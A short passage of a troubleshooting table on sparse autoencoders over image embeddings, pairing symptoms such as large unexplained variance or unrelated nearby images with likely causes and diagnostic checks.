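| The residual is much larger in a new collection | Concepts missing from the dictionary | Train an SAE on the new images and compare the unexplained variance |
| Unrelated images are close even with a new SAE | Embedding lacks the relevant features | Compare the neighbours with those from a model trained on that kind of image |
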